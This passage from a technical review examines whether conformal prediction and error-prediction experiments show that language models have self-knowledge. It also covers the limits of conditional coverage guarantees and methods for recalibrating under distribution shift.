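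In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b both wrote the biographies and scored them, and its scores preserved more true claims than Qwen3-8B's did. This could reflect self-knowledge, or gpt-oss-20b could be better at judging biographies regardless of who wrote them. If it is the better judge, its scores should also preserve more true claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B, an advantage that self-knowledge would not explain. The entailment model, with 184 million parameters, produced about as many non-empty and sufficient outputs as gpt-oss-20b.

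The comparison therefore doesn't support attributing self-knowledge to the answering model in any of the three senses: containing information about its errors, using that information, or having it when an equally able outsider does not. It shows that a filter can be useful without any of them. To test unaided self-knowledge, a conformal experiment would have to use the same texts, division into claims, labels and calibration questions for every scorer, and give none of them the reference texts. The labels would have to record whether a claim is true, not whether one document supports it. The researchers could then change only the scorer and compare how many true claims survive at the same target.

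They would also have to calibrate on text from the same answering model. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold on GPT-4's answers and applied it to Qwen3-4B's, the success rate could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Some entailment scorers met the target in that test, but they discarded many true claims and missed the target with other answering models. The success rate also fell below the target when the researchers planted errors only in the test texts. In mathematics, it dropped sharply even when they altered only a tenth of the true claims.

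### A model against its peers

To test whether a model has an advantage in judging itself, researchers can have two models predict each other's errors as well as their own. Xiao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU. They trained each model on about 10,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right, then tested it on about 3,500 more. The predictor received only the question in one version and both the question and the answer in the other. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor.

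| Predictor | Qwen's results, from the question | Llama's results, from the question | Qwen's results, from question and answer | Llama's results, from question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen detected Llama's errors much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which lets it check whether an answer is right. When the predictors saw only the question, they had no answer to check, and the two models performed about equally well.

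The paper's main evidence for this is accuracy, which is an insensitive measure here because Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right. A predictor that always predicted that Qwen would be right would do about as well as the trained ones, which scored 83.1% and 82.8% on Qwen's results. The AUROC figures allow for a small effect. With only the question visible, Qwen's lead over Llama was 0.031 on Qwen's own results and 0.006 on Llama's, as we would expect if each model had some extra information about itself. But when the answers were visible, Qwen's lead was larger on Llama's results (0.087) than on its own (0.054).

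Training might have hidden an advantage the models started with, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without that training. Qwen3-8B predicted all five models' results best. Gemma 3 4B judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.59, while Qwen3-8B judged them with an AUROC of 0.82.

Graded answers from other models were more useful than self-prediction. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models and used it to predict Llama3-70B's errors. Qwen's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama's own yes-or-no judgment without training. When errors were limited to 5% of the answers given, the system could answer 30% more questions using Qwen's scores than using Llama's own confidence. Conformal abstention built on Qwen's scores would look impressive, and a reader could easily attribute its performance to Llama's self-knowledge, even though the information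 came from Qwen and the graded answers.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons over all questions can hide privileged self-knowledge. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained probes to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question.

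Across all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Gemma's activations were the best predictor of its own results, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' results. In mathematics, even an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but doesn't answer questions, did as well as the model's own activations. Reducing each factual question to its names and nouns preserved much of the probes' accuracy, so the probes relied largely on whether the subject was familiar.

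This comparison may be flawed because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe on Llama's activations can therefore predict Gemma's success by detecting Llama's own. Even if each model has private information about itself, the two probes may do equally well, and the comparison would then not reveal that information.

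Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only where exactly one of the two models was right, a kind of question Kadavath and colleagues had looked at in 2022. They didn't train on those questions alone because a probe could then have predicted Gemma's success by detecting Llama's failure. On the factual questions, a model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in mathematics they had no advantage. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any model can detect.

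The advantage of a model's own probe over the best outside probe is real but very small, about 0.02 in AUROC, or some 5% of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect one. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage remained statistically significant in nine of twelve factual combinations. But on these questions even a model's own probe was close to chance, with an AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

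Part of the gap may also arise because the outside probe is at a disadvantage. Signs of Llama's success usually help to predict Gemma's, but they are misleading on questions that only one of the models gets right. A gap could then appear because Llama's activations contain information about Llama, even if Gemma's contain little about Gemma. Either kind of information would count as privileged self-knowledge in one of the models, but the size of the gap overstates its value. Users also can't identify these questions in advance, because finding them requires marking both models' answers.

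Evidence of a clearer advantage comes from a different task. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. An observer, itself a language model, then predicts the first model's verdict on a similar patient who differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

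(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has removed a third of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help the observer, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 for GPT-5. Some of this advantage could come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering and the other model never saw. But the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they do not produce such reasoning.

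This is evidence of privileged self-knowledge about behaviour. It doesn't conflict with the results of Xiao and colleagues, because predicting what a model will say is a different problem from predicting whether it will be right. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in every patient over sixty and explains that it goes by age. The explanation helps an observer predict the model's diagnoses even though the rule is bad. However, about 6% to 15% of the explanations in the study led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For instance, GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a traffic dilemma by a principle of not taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the pedestrians' sexes were reversed.

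The evidence on correctness thus supports the privileged sense only weakly, and only for facts. Ordinary answer sets would be a poor further test, because the right option on a multiple-choice question is the same whichever model answers. An outsider who knows the subject better will produce smaller sets even without any information about the answering model.

Abstention gives a fairer test. Researchers could fix Gemma's answers and their labels, then choose which answers to release using a score from Gemma's activations and, separately, one from Llama's. Both scores would need the same amount of training data and the same calibration questions. The researchers would compare the share of answers released under each score when at most 5% of those released may be wrong, then repeat the experiment with Llama's answers. If Gemma's activations are simply more informative, they should help about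 equally with both models' answers, whereas privileged self-knowledge should give each model an extra advantage on its own. The results of Ashuach and colleagues over all questions suggest that this extra advantage would be hard to detect.

### Scores from internal activations

A model may contain more information about its errors than its output shows, even if an outsider can predict those errors as well as the model can. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses such information as a conformal score. It changes nothing else in the method, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

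A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces probabilities for the next token. Wang and colleagues applied the same final conversion to the activations at every layer. For a sampled answer y to a question x, let H_ℓ(y | x) be the average of minus the logarithm of the probabilities that layer ℓ gives to the answer's tokens. It is high when the answer looks improbable at that layer. They computed it with the question in the prompt and again without it, and took the difference:

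I_ℓ(x → y) = H_ℓ(y | no question) − H_ℓ(y | x).

Summed over the layers, this measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer throughout the network. For each question, the method rescales the totals so that the lowest among the samples becomes 0 and the highest 1, then averages them over samples that gave the same answer. The final score gives equal weight to this average and the share of samples that gave the answer.

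Suppose 12 of 20 samples give answer A, with an average rescaled total of 0.4, and the other 8 give answer B, with an average of 0.9. Averaging these totals with each answer's share of the samples gives A a score of (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.50 and B a score of (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. B ranks above A, although agreement across samples alone would rank A first.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with SConU-Pro, a conformal method that relies on sampled outputs, on five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The improvement was clearest on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when they calibrated on one subject and tested on another. Averaged over the models, the sets shrank from 2.17 to 1.80 answers, and the share of sets without a right answer fell from 14.4% to 11.9%. Because the sets became smaller and also missed less often, this is good evidence of a better ranking. When the calibration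 and test questions came from the same collection of medical exams, the sets shrank only slightly, from 1.70 to 1.63 answers for one model and from 1.64 to 1.58 for another.

These results support the most modest sense of self-knowledge, that a model contains information about which answers are right. A program outside the model extracted that information, and the experiment didn't require the model to use it. The information also may not be unique to the model that wrote the answers. The calculation needs only the text of the question and the answer, so researchers could run Qwen's answers through Llama's layers and get the same kind of score. The paper mainly compares its score with scores based on outputs, not with scores from another model's activations.

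The rescaling also limits the score because it preserves the order of the answers to one question but discards differences between questions. A question where every sample had a low total looks the same as one where every sample had a high total. By the published formula, an answer that all the samples share gets only 0.5, because their totals are equal and rescale to zero. On a multiple-choice question, an answer with 60% of the samples and the highest total gets 0.8. The score is therefore much better suited to ranking the answers to a question than to showing which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

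### Errors that a self-assessment cannot reach

Agolli argues that a model asked to check its work may be unable to draw on information in its own activations, even if a program can read that information there. Agolli adds that the model could even act on the information without being able to use it when assessing itself.

The argument concerns epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while judging that the belief isn't justified. In Agolli's main example, an AI agent examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually faulty, but doesn't find a mistake in it. The warning happens to be wrong. The agent accepts the warning when assessing its own reasoning, but still believes the software has the flaw.

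The obvious remedy is to withdraw any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. This is sensible for an agent that can't tell good warnings from bad ones, because most of the warnings are right. Agolli replies that the process that keeps or drops conclusions might respond to an internal signal of sound reasoning that isn't available to the self-assessment. In an invented example, an agent has received warnings about 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 are sound and 900 defective. The signal is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the defective ones, and the self-assessment relies on a separate check.

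| Signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But an agent that follows the signal keeps 140 conclusions, and deferring to the self-assessment would make it discard 101 of them, 57 of which are sound. A self-assessment can therefore be reliable in general but wrong in most of the cases where it would change the agent's decision. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each defective one, deferring to the self-assessment lowers its total from 50 to 37.

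The agent's objections to its own conclusions are still useful. Among the conclusions it keeps, 44 of the 101 that fail its self-assessment are defective, compared with one of the 39 that pass. Agolli concludes that an objection should prompt further checking but not automatically force a withdrawal. Training the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree would not be a safe alternative, because the agent could reach agreement by making either one worse.

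A score that combined the two sources could let conformal abstention give a guarantee that neither source could support alone. In the same example, the sound conclusions are true and the defective ones are false. Releasing only the conclusions that the self-assessment approves would give 60, a third of them wrong. Releasing only those with the signal present would give 140, about a third of them wrong. Requiring both would leave 39 conclusions, of which one (2.6%) would be wrong.

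Agolli's example establishes a possibility, and Agolli states that nobody has shown a current system to work this way. The experiments the paper cites concern whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them is sound, and a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. The probes of Orgad and colleagues detected a model's errors better than the model's own verdicts did, but they transferred poorly from one dataset to another. There is also some evidence that models can report on their internal states. In an experiment that Agolli describes, Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its own state. The most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

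A conformal experiment could measure how much information a model contains that is missing from its stated confidence. It would compare scores from a probe on the model's activations with scores from its stated confidence, keeping the model, its answers, the labels and the calibration questions fixed. If the probe allowed the system to release many more answers at the same error rate, the model would contain information that its stated confidence lacks. The experiment would also need a second probe, trained only on the wording of the questions. Unless this probe did worse than the first, the information might only be about which questions are hard.

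Such an experiment couldn't show whether the model uses the information, because the probe, not the model, reads it. To test that, Agolli proposes intervening on the model. Researchers would strengthen or weaken the signal while leaving the reviewer's warning the same, and see whether the agent's decision to keep its conclusion changes while its self-assessment doesn't. They would then leave the signal alone and vary the reviewer's record. If the self-assessment changed and the decision did not, the two would depend on separate information. Calibration labels usually record only whether an answer is right, so testing the argument about sound reasoning would also require some cases where a bad argument reaches a true conclusion and others where a good argument reaches a false one.

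## Average coverage and the reliability of a single answer

The coverage guarantee is an average over many questions, so it can hold even if the system does badly on the kind of question a user asks. Self-knowledge would require information about whether a particular answer is right.

Suppose 80% of the questions people ask a system are easy and 20% are hard, and the developer uses one threshold for all of them. The answer set contains a right answer for 97.5% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is

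0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 78% + 12% = 90%.

The system meets a 90% target exactly. But on hard questions it fails 40% of the time, four times the stated error level.

Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error level that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could object to the 5% figure. He also tested a spam filter with a 5% error level and found that, averaged over eight runs, its prediction sets left out the correct label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam.

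### Why no method can promise 90% on every question

Conditional coverage is coverage for one particular question or kind of question. For a single question x, the requirement would be

P(the set contains a right answer | the question is x) ≥ 1 − α.

If the question has one fixed right answer, the probability comes from the draw of calibration questions and from any randomness in the method. Ideally, a method would meet this requirement for every question x, without assumptions about how questions and answers are related. Vovk proved that any such method has to return very large sets, building on a result in Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

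The proof uses the fact that calibration data almost never include the question at hand. If a four-option question accounts for one in a million of the questions users ask, a calibration set of 1,000 questions has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Suppose two worlds differ only in the right answer to this question, which is A in one and D in the other. At least 99.9% of the time, the calibration data are the same in both worlds, so the method has to treat the question the same way in both.

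In the second world, the method must include D at least 90% of the time. It therefore includes D at least 89.9% of the time in the first world, where D is wrong. The same argument applies to B and C, so each option is in the set at least 89.9% of the time. The average set therefore has at least 3.596 options, almost the same as the 3.6 that random scores produce.

Vovk's theorem applies when every exact question has probability zero. The average set must then contain at least a fraction 1 − α of all the options. When the prediction is a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, the interval must be infinitely long. The theorem doesn't apply to a question that comes up often, because the developer can calibrate on earlier instances of that question alone.

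A better model doesn't avoid the problem, because the guarantee must hold even if the model is wrong about this question. The model may know the answer, but graded answers to other questions can't prove that it does. The theorem therefore limits what calibration can guarantee and has no bearing on what a model knows.

Even perfect conditional coverage would not be evidence of self-knowledge, because the earlier trick of returning all four options nine times out of ten, and an empty set otherwise, gives 90% coverage on every question.

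Lei and Wasserman built a method whose coverage at each input approaches the target as the amount of data grows, provided that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes. This assumption is plausible for many medical measurements but risky for text, where adding the word "not" to a question can change the right answer.

### Guarantees for groups of questions

A natural compromise is to promise coverage for every reasonably large group of questions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studied this compromise using the example of a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. Her predictions could have 95% coverage on average and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as she did well enough with older patients. The researchers asked what it would take to have 95% coverage in every group that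 makes up at least 10% of patients.

One solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the failures were in one group with 10% of the patients, only 5% of that group's predictions would fail. In general, the overall error level must be α × δ, where α is the error rate allowed within a group and δ is the share of the smallest group to be protected. This makes the intervals much wider, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

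The difficulty is that "every group" includes groups nobody would think of. In the example with easy and hard questions, the 10% of questions whose sets contain no right answer form a group with zero coverage.

A developer can do much better if she chooses the groups in advance. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several partial ways around the impossibility result, most of which restrict the guarantee to predefined groups. If the groups don't overlap, she can calibrate each one separately, and the rank argument applies within each group. When Vovk did this for the spam filter, the error rates were about 5.1% for both legitimate emails and spam.

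In the example with two groups, separate thresholds would give the hard questions larger sets and the easy questions smaller ones. This requires more labelling, because every group needs its own calibration data. Vovk suggests that a typical group should have at least about 100 examples, so fifty groups would need about 5,000.

When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues propose computing a threshold for each group a case belongs to and using the most cautious one. This gives useful intervals only if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. Suppose the groups are all neighbourhoods of similar questions, where similarity is measured by the distance between embeddings of 768 numbers each, a common size. Their theorem implies that 383 labelled examples would be too few to improve on lowering the overall error level.

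### Adapting the threshold and the error level

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied group guarantees to claim filtering. They start from another way of writing conditional coverage. Let I be 1 if the filtered text has no false claims and 0 if it has at least one. Coverage is exactly 1 − α for every question if

E[f(X) × (I − (1 − α))] = 0

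for every function f of the question X. The function f works as a weight. If f is 1 for questions about medicines and 0 for all others, the equation says that coverage on questions about medicines is 1 − α. Requiring the equation for every f is impossible, so the researchers require it only for weighted sums of features that the developer chooses. These features can mark overlapping groups or measure something continuous, such as the length of the question.

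Quantile regression now fits the threshold to the calibration data as a function of the features. At α = 0.1, it penalizes a threshold that is one unit too low nine times as much as one that is one unit too high. If more than 10% of the texts in a group needed a higher threshold than they got, raising the group's thresholds would reduce the total penalty. The best fit therefore leaves about 10% of each group with a false claim. The regression also includes the new question, with a provisional score, so that it treats the new question just like the calibration questions.

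The second part of the method lets the error level vary. For example, when GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at 90% removed nearly the whole answer, while filtering at 63% kept almost all of it. The program learns from separate labelled data which level will usually preserve at least 70% of the claims, and reports it to the user. The method guarantees that the reported levels are calibrated within each chosen group. Among texts with reported levels between 70% and 80%, for example, the share without false claims equals the average reported level. On medical questions, the levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed shares.

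Finally, Cherian and colleagues learn a better score by combining three of the signals that Mohri and Hashimoto had tested (agreement across samples, stated confidence and order of appearance) with the probability the model gives to the letter T when asked to answer T or F. They optimize the weights to preserve the most claims after calibration. On the medical questions, with a fixed target of 90%, the filter kept an average of 39% of claims with the combined score and 24% with agreement alone.

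A level that varies between answers is more useful to someone with a single question than a constant 90%. A user who sees 63% learns that this text is riskier than one with 85%. But the 63% is still a frequency among texts with similar levels, and it doesn't directly measure the model's doubt. The program could have raised the level to 90% by deleting more claims from the answer. The features used to set the level include the question's source dataset and the lengths of the question and answer, which an outsider can see, and the average agreement between the model's samples.

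In a second experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote biographies of 8,516 people, and the researchers used the monthly views of each person's Wikipedia page as the feature. Coverage varied with the person's popularity under a single threshold, but the adaptive threshold kept it close to the target at every level of popularity, because the filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. The scores were less informative here than on the medical questions, so the researchers allowed up to three false claims per biography. If they had allowed none, the reported level would rarely have exceeded 50%.

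### Two methods from 2026

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, adapt the threshold for sets of sampled answers. In their test on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B wrote five answers to each problem and a separate, much larger verifier scored them. The researchers used the average verifier score to divide the problems into five equal groups by difficulty, then reported coverage in the worst group against a target of 95%.

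| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all problems | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Learned threshold, no conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| Conditional Factuality Control | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |

Adapting the threshold clearly improved coverage in the worst group, but it was still well below 95%. The conformal correction did not improve worst-group coverage on this test. The sets are smaller mostly because another rule cuts off each set after its best accepted answer. Without that rule, and with a slightly stricter error level, the sets averaged 4.59 answers. Returning only the top-ranked answer did nearly as well in the worst group with far smaller sets.

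The gains were larger on trivia questions with a 70% target. Coverage in the worse of two groups rose from 49.3% with a single threshold to 62.8% with a feature-based threshold, and to 69.2% with the stricter version. These results depended on the choice of features. When the threshold was based only on how varied the sampled answers were, coverage in the worse group was 45.1%, lower than with a single threshold.

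*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) adapts claim filtering to each new prompt without requiring a label for the prompt's group. A small neural network uses an embedding of the prompt to predict how much uncertainty the filter can allow. The program divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction and applies one threshold to the results.

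One experiment used eight categories of text, such as inventions and landmarks, with 300 texts in each and a coverage target of 80%. For texts by Mistral 7B, an ordinary threshold gave coverage from 73% for landmarks to 86% for inventions. The adaptive method narrowed the range to 79–82%. The average distance from the target fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.9 for Mistral, and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B.

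Those figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. In a single split, coverage in a category typically differed from its average by five or six points, partly because only about 90 texts per category were left for testing. The formal guarantee is also still an average over all prompts, and it would hold even if the neural network's predictions were useless.

The adaptive method deleted 82.0% of Mistral's correct claims, compared with 82.2% for the ordinary threshold. It spread the errors more evenly among the categories but was hardly better at separating true claims from false ones. The neural network's only input is the prompt, so it adds information about which topics are difficult, and an outsider could learn that from the same labelled examples.

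### Who chooses the groups and the labels

In all these methods, researchers decide what the guarantee or adjustment applies to. Cherian and colleagues chose page views and the source of the question, and the GSM8K groups came from the verifier's scores. A user may care about a group the researchers left out, such as questions about medicines for children.

The labels can also be less reliable for some groups than for others. For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the claims in its own answers by comparing them with reference answers. In one dataset, language models had also written most of the reference answers. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and had people check 40 of its labels. Agreement was good (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but the check covered only five claims in each of eight categories, too few to show whether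 the judge is equally accurate in all of them. If a judge were too lenient about obscure subjects, measured coverage could look even across groups even if true coverage varied.

Guarantees for two groups don't carry over to the questions that belong to both. Suppose 200 questions are about medicines and 200 are about children, with 20 in both groups. If the system fails only on those 20, coverage is 90% in each group but zero for questions about medicines for children. The developer could make the overlap a third group, but 20 questions are few to calibrate on, and dividing them further by the child's age or the type of medicine would leave even fewer in each group.

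### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many groups, and the frequency of an outcome usually differs between them. A question about a medicine for a child might also be long, written in Spanish, and one on which the model's samples agree. If coverage in those three groups is 92%, 81% and 97% respectively, the data alone don't determine which figure to quote to the person who asked. The narrowest group would be the most relevant, but it may contain only this question.

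Making predictions for many questions removes some of the arbitrariness. In the example with easy and hard questions, suppose one forecaster gives every answer set a 90% chance of containing a right answer, while another gives 97.5% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones. They disagree by 30 points on the hard questions, which are a fifth of the total. A developer can test the two forecasts by marking 200 hard questions. If about 120 of the sets contain a right answer, she can reject the 90% forecast for hard questions and replace it with 60%.

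The same step works whenever two forecasters differ substantially on a large share of questions. Where one forecast is consistently higher, at least one of the two must be wrong on average, and correcting that forecaster reduces its average squared error. Here the reduction is 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the forecasters no longer differ by much on many questions. Two conflicting sets of predictions therefore can't both remain equally well supported once someone has tested their disagreements.

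This helps much less with one answer. If one forecaster gives a single question 90% and the other gives it 60%, marking it shows only whether the set contained a right answer, and either result is compatible with both forecasts. Forecasters can also agree because they lack the same information. Both might give every hard question 60% and be right on average without knowing which 40% of the sets will fail.

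Improving on 60% requires a signal that divides the hard questions further, and the model's own confidence could provide it. Suppose the model's samples mostly agree on half of the hard questions, and 95% of the prediction sets for those questions contain a right answer, compared with 25% for the other half. The average is still 60%, but a user who knows how much the samples agree can judge much better whether to trust a particular set. A split like this, within a group that outsiders already recognize as hard, would be better evidence of self-knowledge than 90% coverage in every group, though another model might be able to find the same split.

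Average coverage is useful even though it doesn't show how reliable a single answer is. A calibrated confidence of 70% has the same limitation, because it is also a frequency over a group of answers. If a company checks ten thousand answers a week and loses the same amount on every error, the average is the figure it needs. But the average can mislead someone who asks a hard question, and it can mislead the company too if errors on hard questions cost more.

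## What happens when the questions change

In the example with easy and hard questions, coverage was 90% because easy questions made up 80% of the total. Suppose the system attracts different users and the mix reverses, to 20% easy and 80% hard. The same threshold still gives 97.5% coverage on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, so overall coverage is

0.2 × 97.5% + 0.8 × 60% = 19.5% + 48% = 67.5%.

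The system now fails on almost a third of questions instead of a tenth, although the model, the threshold and the right answers haven't changed. The guarantee required the new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, and they no longer are. Statisticians call any such difference a distribution shift, and more specifically a covariate shift if the mix of questions changes but the relation between a question and its right answer doesn't.

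The developer can restore the guarantee by grading a sample of the new questions and recalibrating. Researchers have also looked for methods that need only the new questions, without their answers.

### Reweighting the old questions

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration question a weight, so that the old questions represent the new mix:

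w(x) = (frequency of question x among the new questions) / (its frequency among the calibration questions).

In the example, an easy question gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a hard one 0.8/0.2 = 4. With 1,000 calibration questions, the 800 easy ones have a total weight of 200 and the 200 hard ones a total of 800, which matches the new mix. At the old threshold, the sets miss the right answer on 20 easy questions (total weight 5) and 80 hard ones (total weight 320). Failures therefore make up 32.5% of the total weight, so the developer can see the problem without grading anything new. She then loosens the threshold until failures make up at most 10% of the weight, counting the new question itself as a failure to be safe.

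To see why this works, suppose we have all n + 1 questions but don't know which is the new one. If they are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. After the mix reverses, a given hard question is 16 times as likely to be the new one as a given easy question. The weighted threshold uses these probabilities instead of equal ones, and the rest of the rank argument is unchanged.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using a linear regression to predict the noise from five features. They created a shift of known size by oversampling some kinds of measurement. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals with a 90% target averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

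The drawback is that a few heavily weighted questions largely determine the threshold, so coverage varies more between calibration sets. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of questions as (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 308 for the 1,000 questions in the example. If a new question has more than a tenth of the total weight, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every option. A kind of question that never occurs among the old ones has no finite weight, so the method doesn't work for it.

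The repair also requires the weights, which the developer can estimate in practice by training a classifier to distinguish old questions from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a question an 80% chance of being new, the question's estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), such estimates can be sensitive to how well the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, and unstable when old and new questions overlap little. For example, raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the weight from 99 to 999.

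Finally, the method assumes that the right answers stay the same. When a country elects a new president, old questions about its president now have the wrong labels, and no weighting can correct them. The model can change too. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2025) warns that the guarantee may fail for models that developers keep training on new domains, because test questions often come from unknown or shifting domains.

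### How much coverage a shift can cost

A developer may not know how the questions have changed. For this case, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved an upper bound on the loss:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

The developer chooses each weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the data. The distance dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the questions and answers and the distribution after the i-th calibration question and the new one swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the questions are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the joint distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and no coverage is lost. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary method.

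When questions are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the source of the i-th question and the source of the new one. If the share of easy questions falls from 80% to 78%, t is 0.02 and the loss is at most about 4 percentage points, though the actual loss in the example would be 0.75 points. After the full reversal, t is 0.6 and the bound is about 84 points, compared with an actual loss of 22.5. The bound is therefore informative mainly when the shift is small.

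The developer can tighten the bound by giving less weight to the questions that probably differ most from the new one. If the mix of questions drifts over time, the developer can multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past, which gives a question from 100 steps ago a weight of about 0.37. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch. Barber and colleagues kept coverage close to the target by using weights fixed in advance.

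This approach requires no frequency ratios and doesn't assume that right answers stay the same. It also keeps the full guarantee if nothing has changed, whereas weights estimated for a shift that didn't happen can lose it. But the developer's guarantee is 90% minus an amount she can't calculate without labels for the new questions. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes this amount is small.

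### Repairs tested on language models

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of the two approaches on six-option questions from MMLU. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects, with 16 open models and a 90% target. With an ordinary threshold, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, as Kumar and colleagues had found for LLaMA-13B. Several models fell short on more than half of the pairs.

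To correct for this, Lin and colleagues turn each question into an embedding of 384 numbers, train a classifier to tell the two subjects apart, and compute the weights from its probabilities. Since a new question's weight could be large enough to make the set include every option, they replace it with the largest weight of any calibration question. Even then, the set includes every option if the effective number of calibration questions is below nine, the same minimum as for ordinary calibration at this error level.

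Median coverage rose for every model, and far fewer pairs fell below the target. The gains were largest where coverage had been worst, and the sets grew only modestly. The method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. It still guarantees only the target coverage minus an unknown amount, which is small if questions with similar embeddings have similar scores. Lin and colleagues warn that the larger sets are not evidence that the model itself has become reliable.

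*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies reweighting to claim filtering when the mix of questions keeps changing. It keeps several estimates of the frequency ratio, restarts them after 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps, and gives more influence to those that have recently done well. It then uses the combined estimate to reweight the calibration texts and set a new threshold for each prompt.

In one experiment, the mix of questions shifted gradually over 2,000 steps, towards longer answers for medical questions and more obscure people for biographies. The target was for 90% of texts to have no counted failure.

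| Method | Medical: texts that passed | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: texts that passed | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Adaptive threshold of Cherian and colleagues | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| One set of weights, estimated from all the new prompts | 84.9% | 85.6% | 89.5% | 76.8% |
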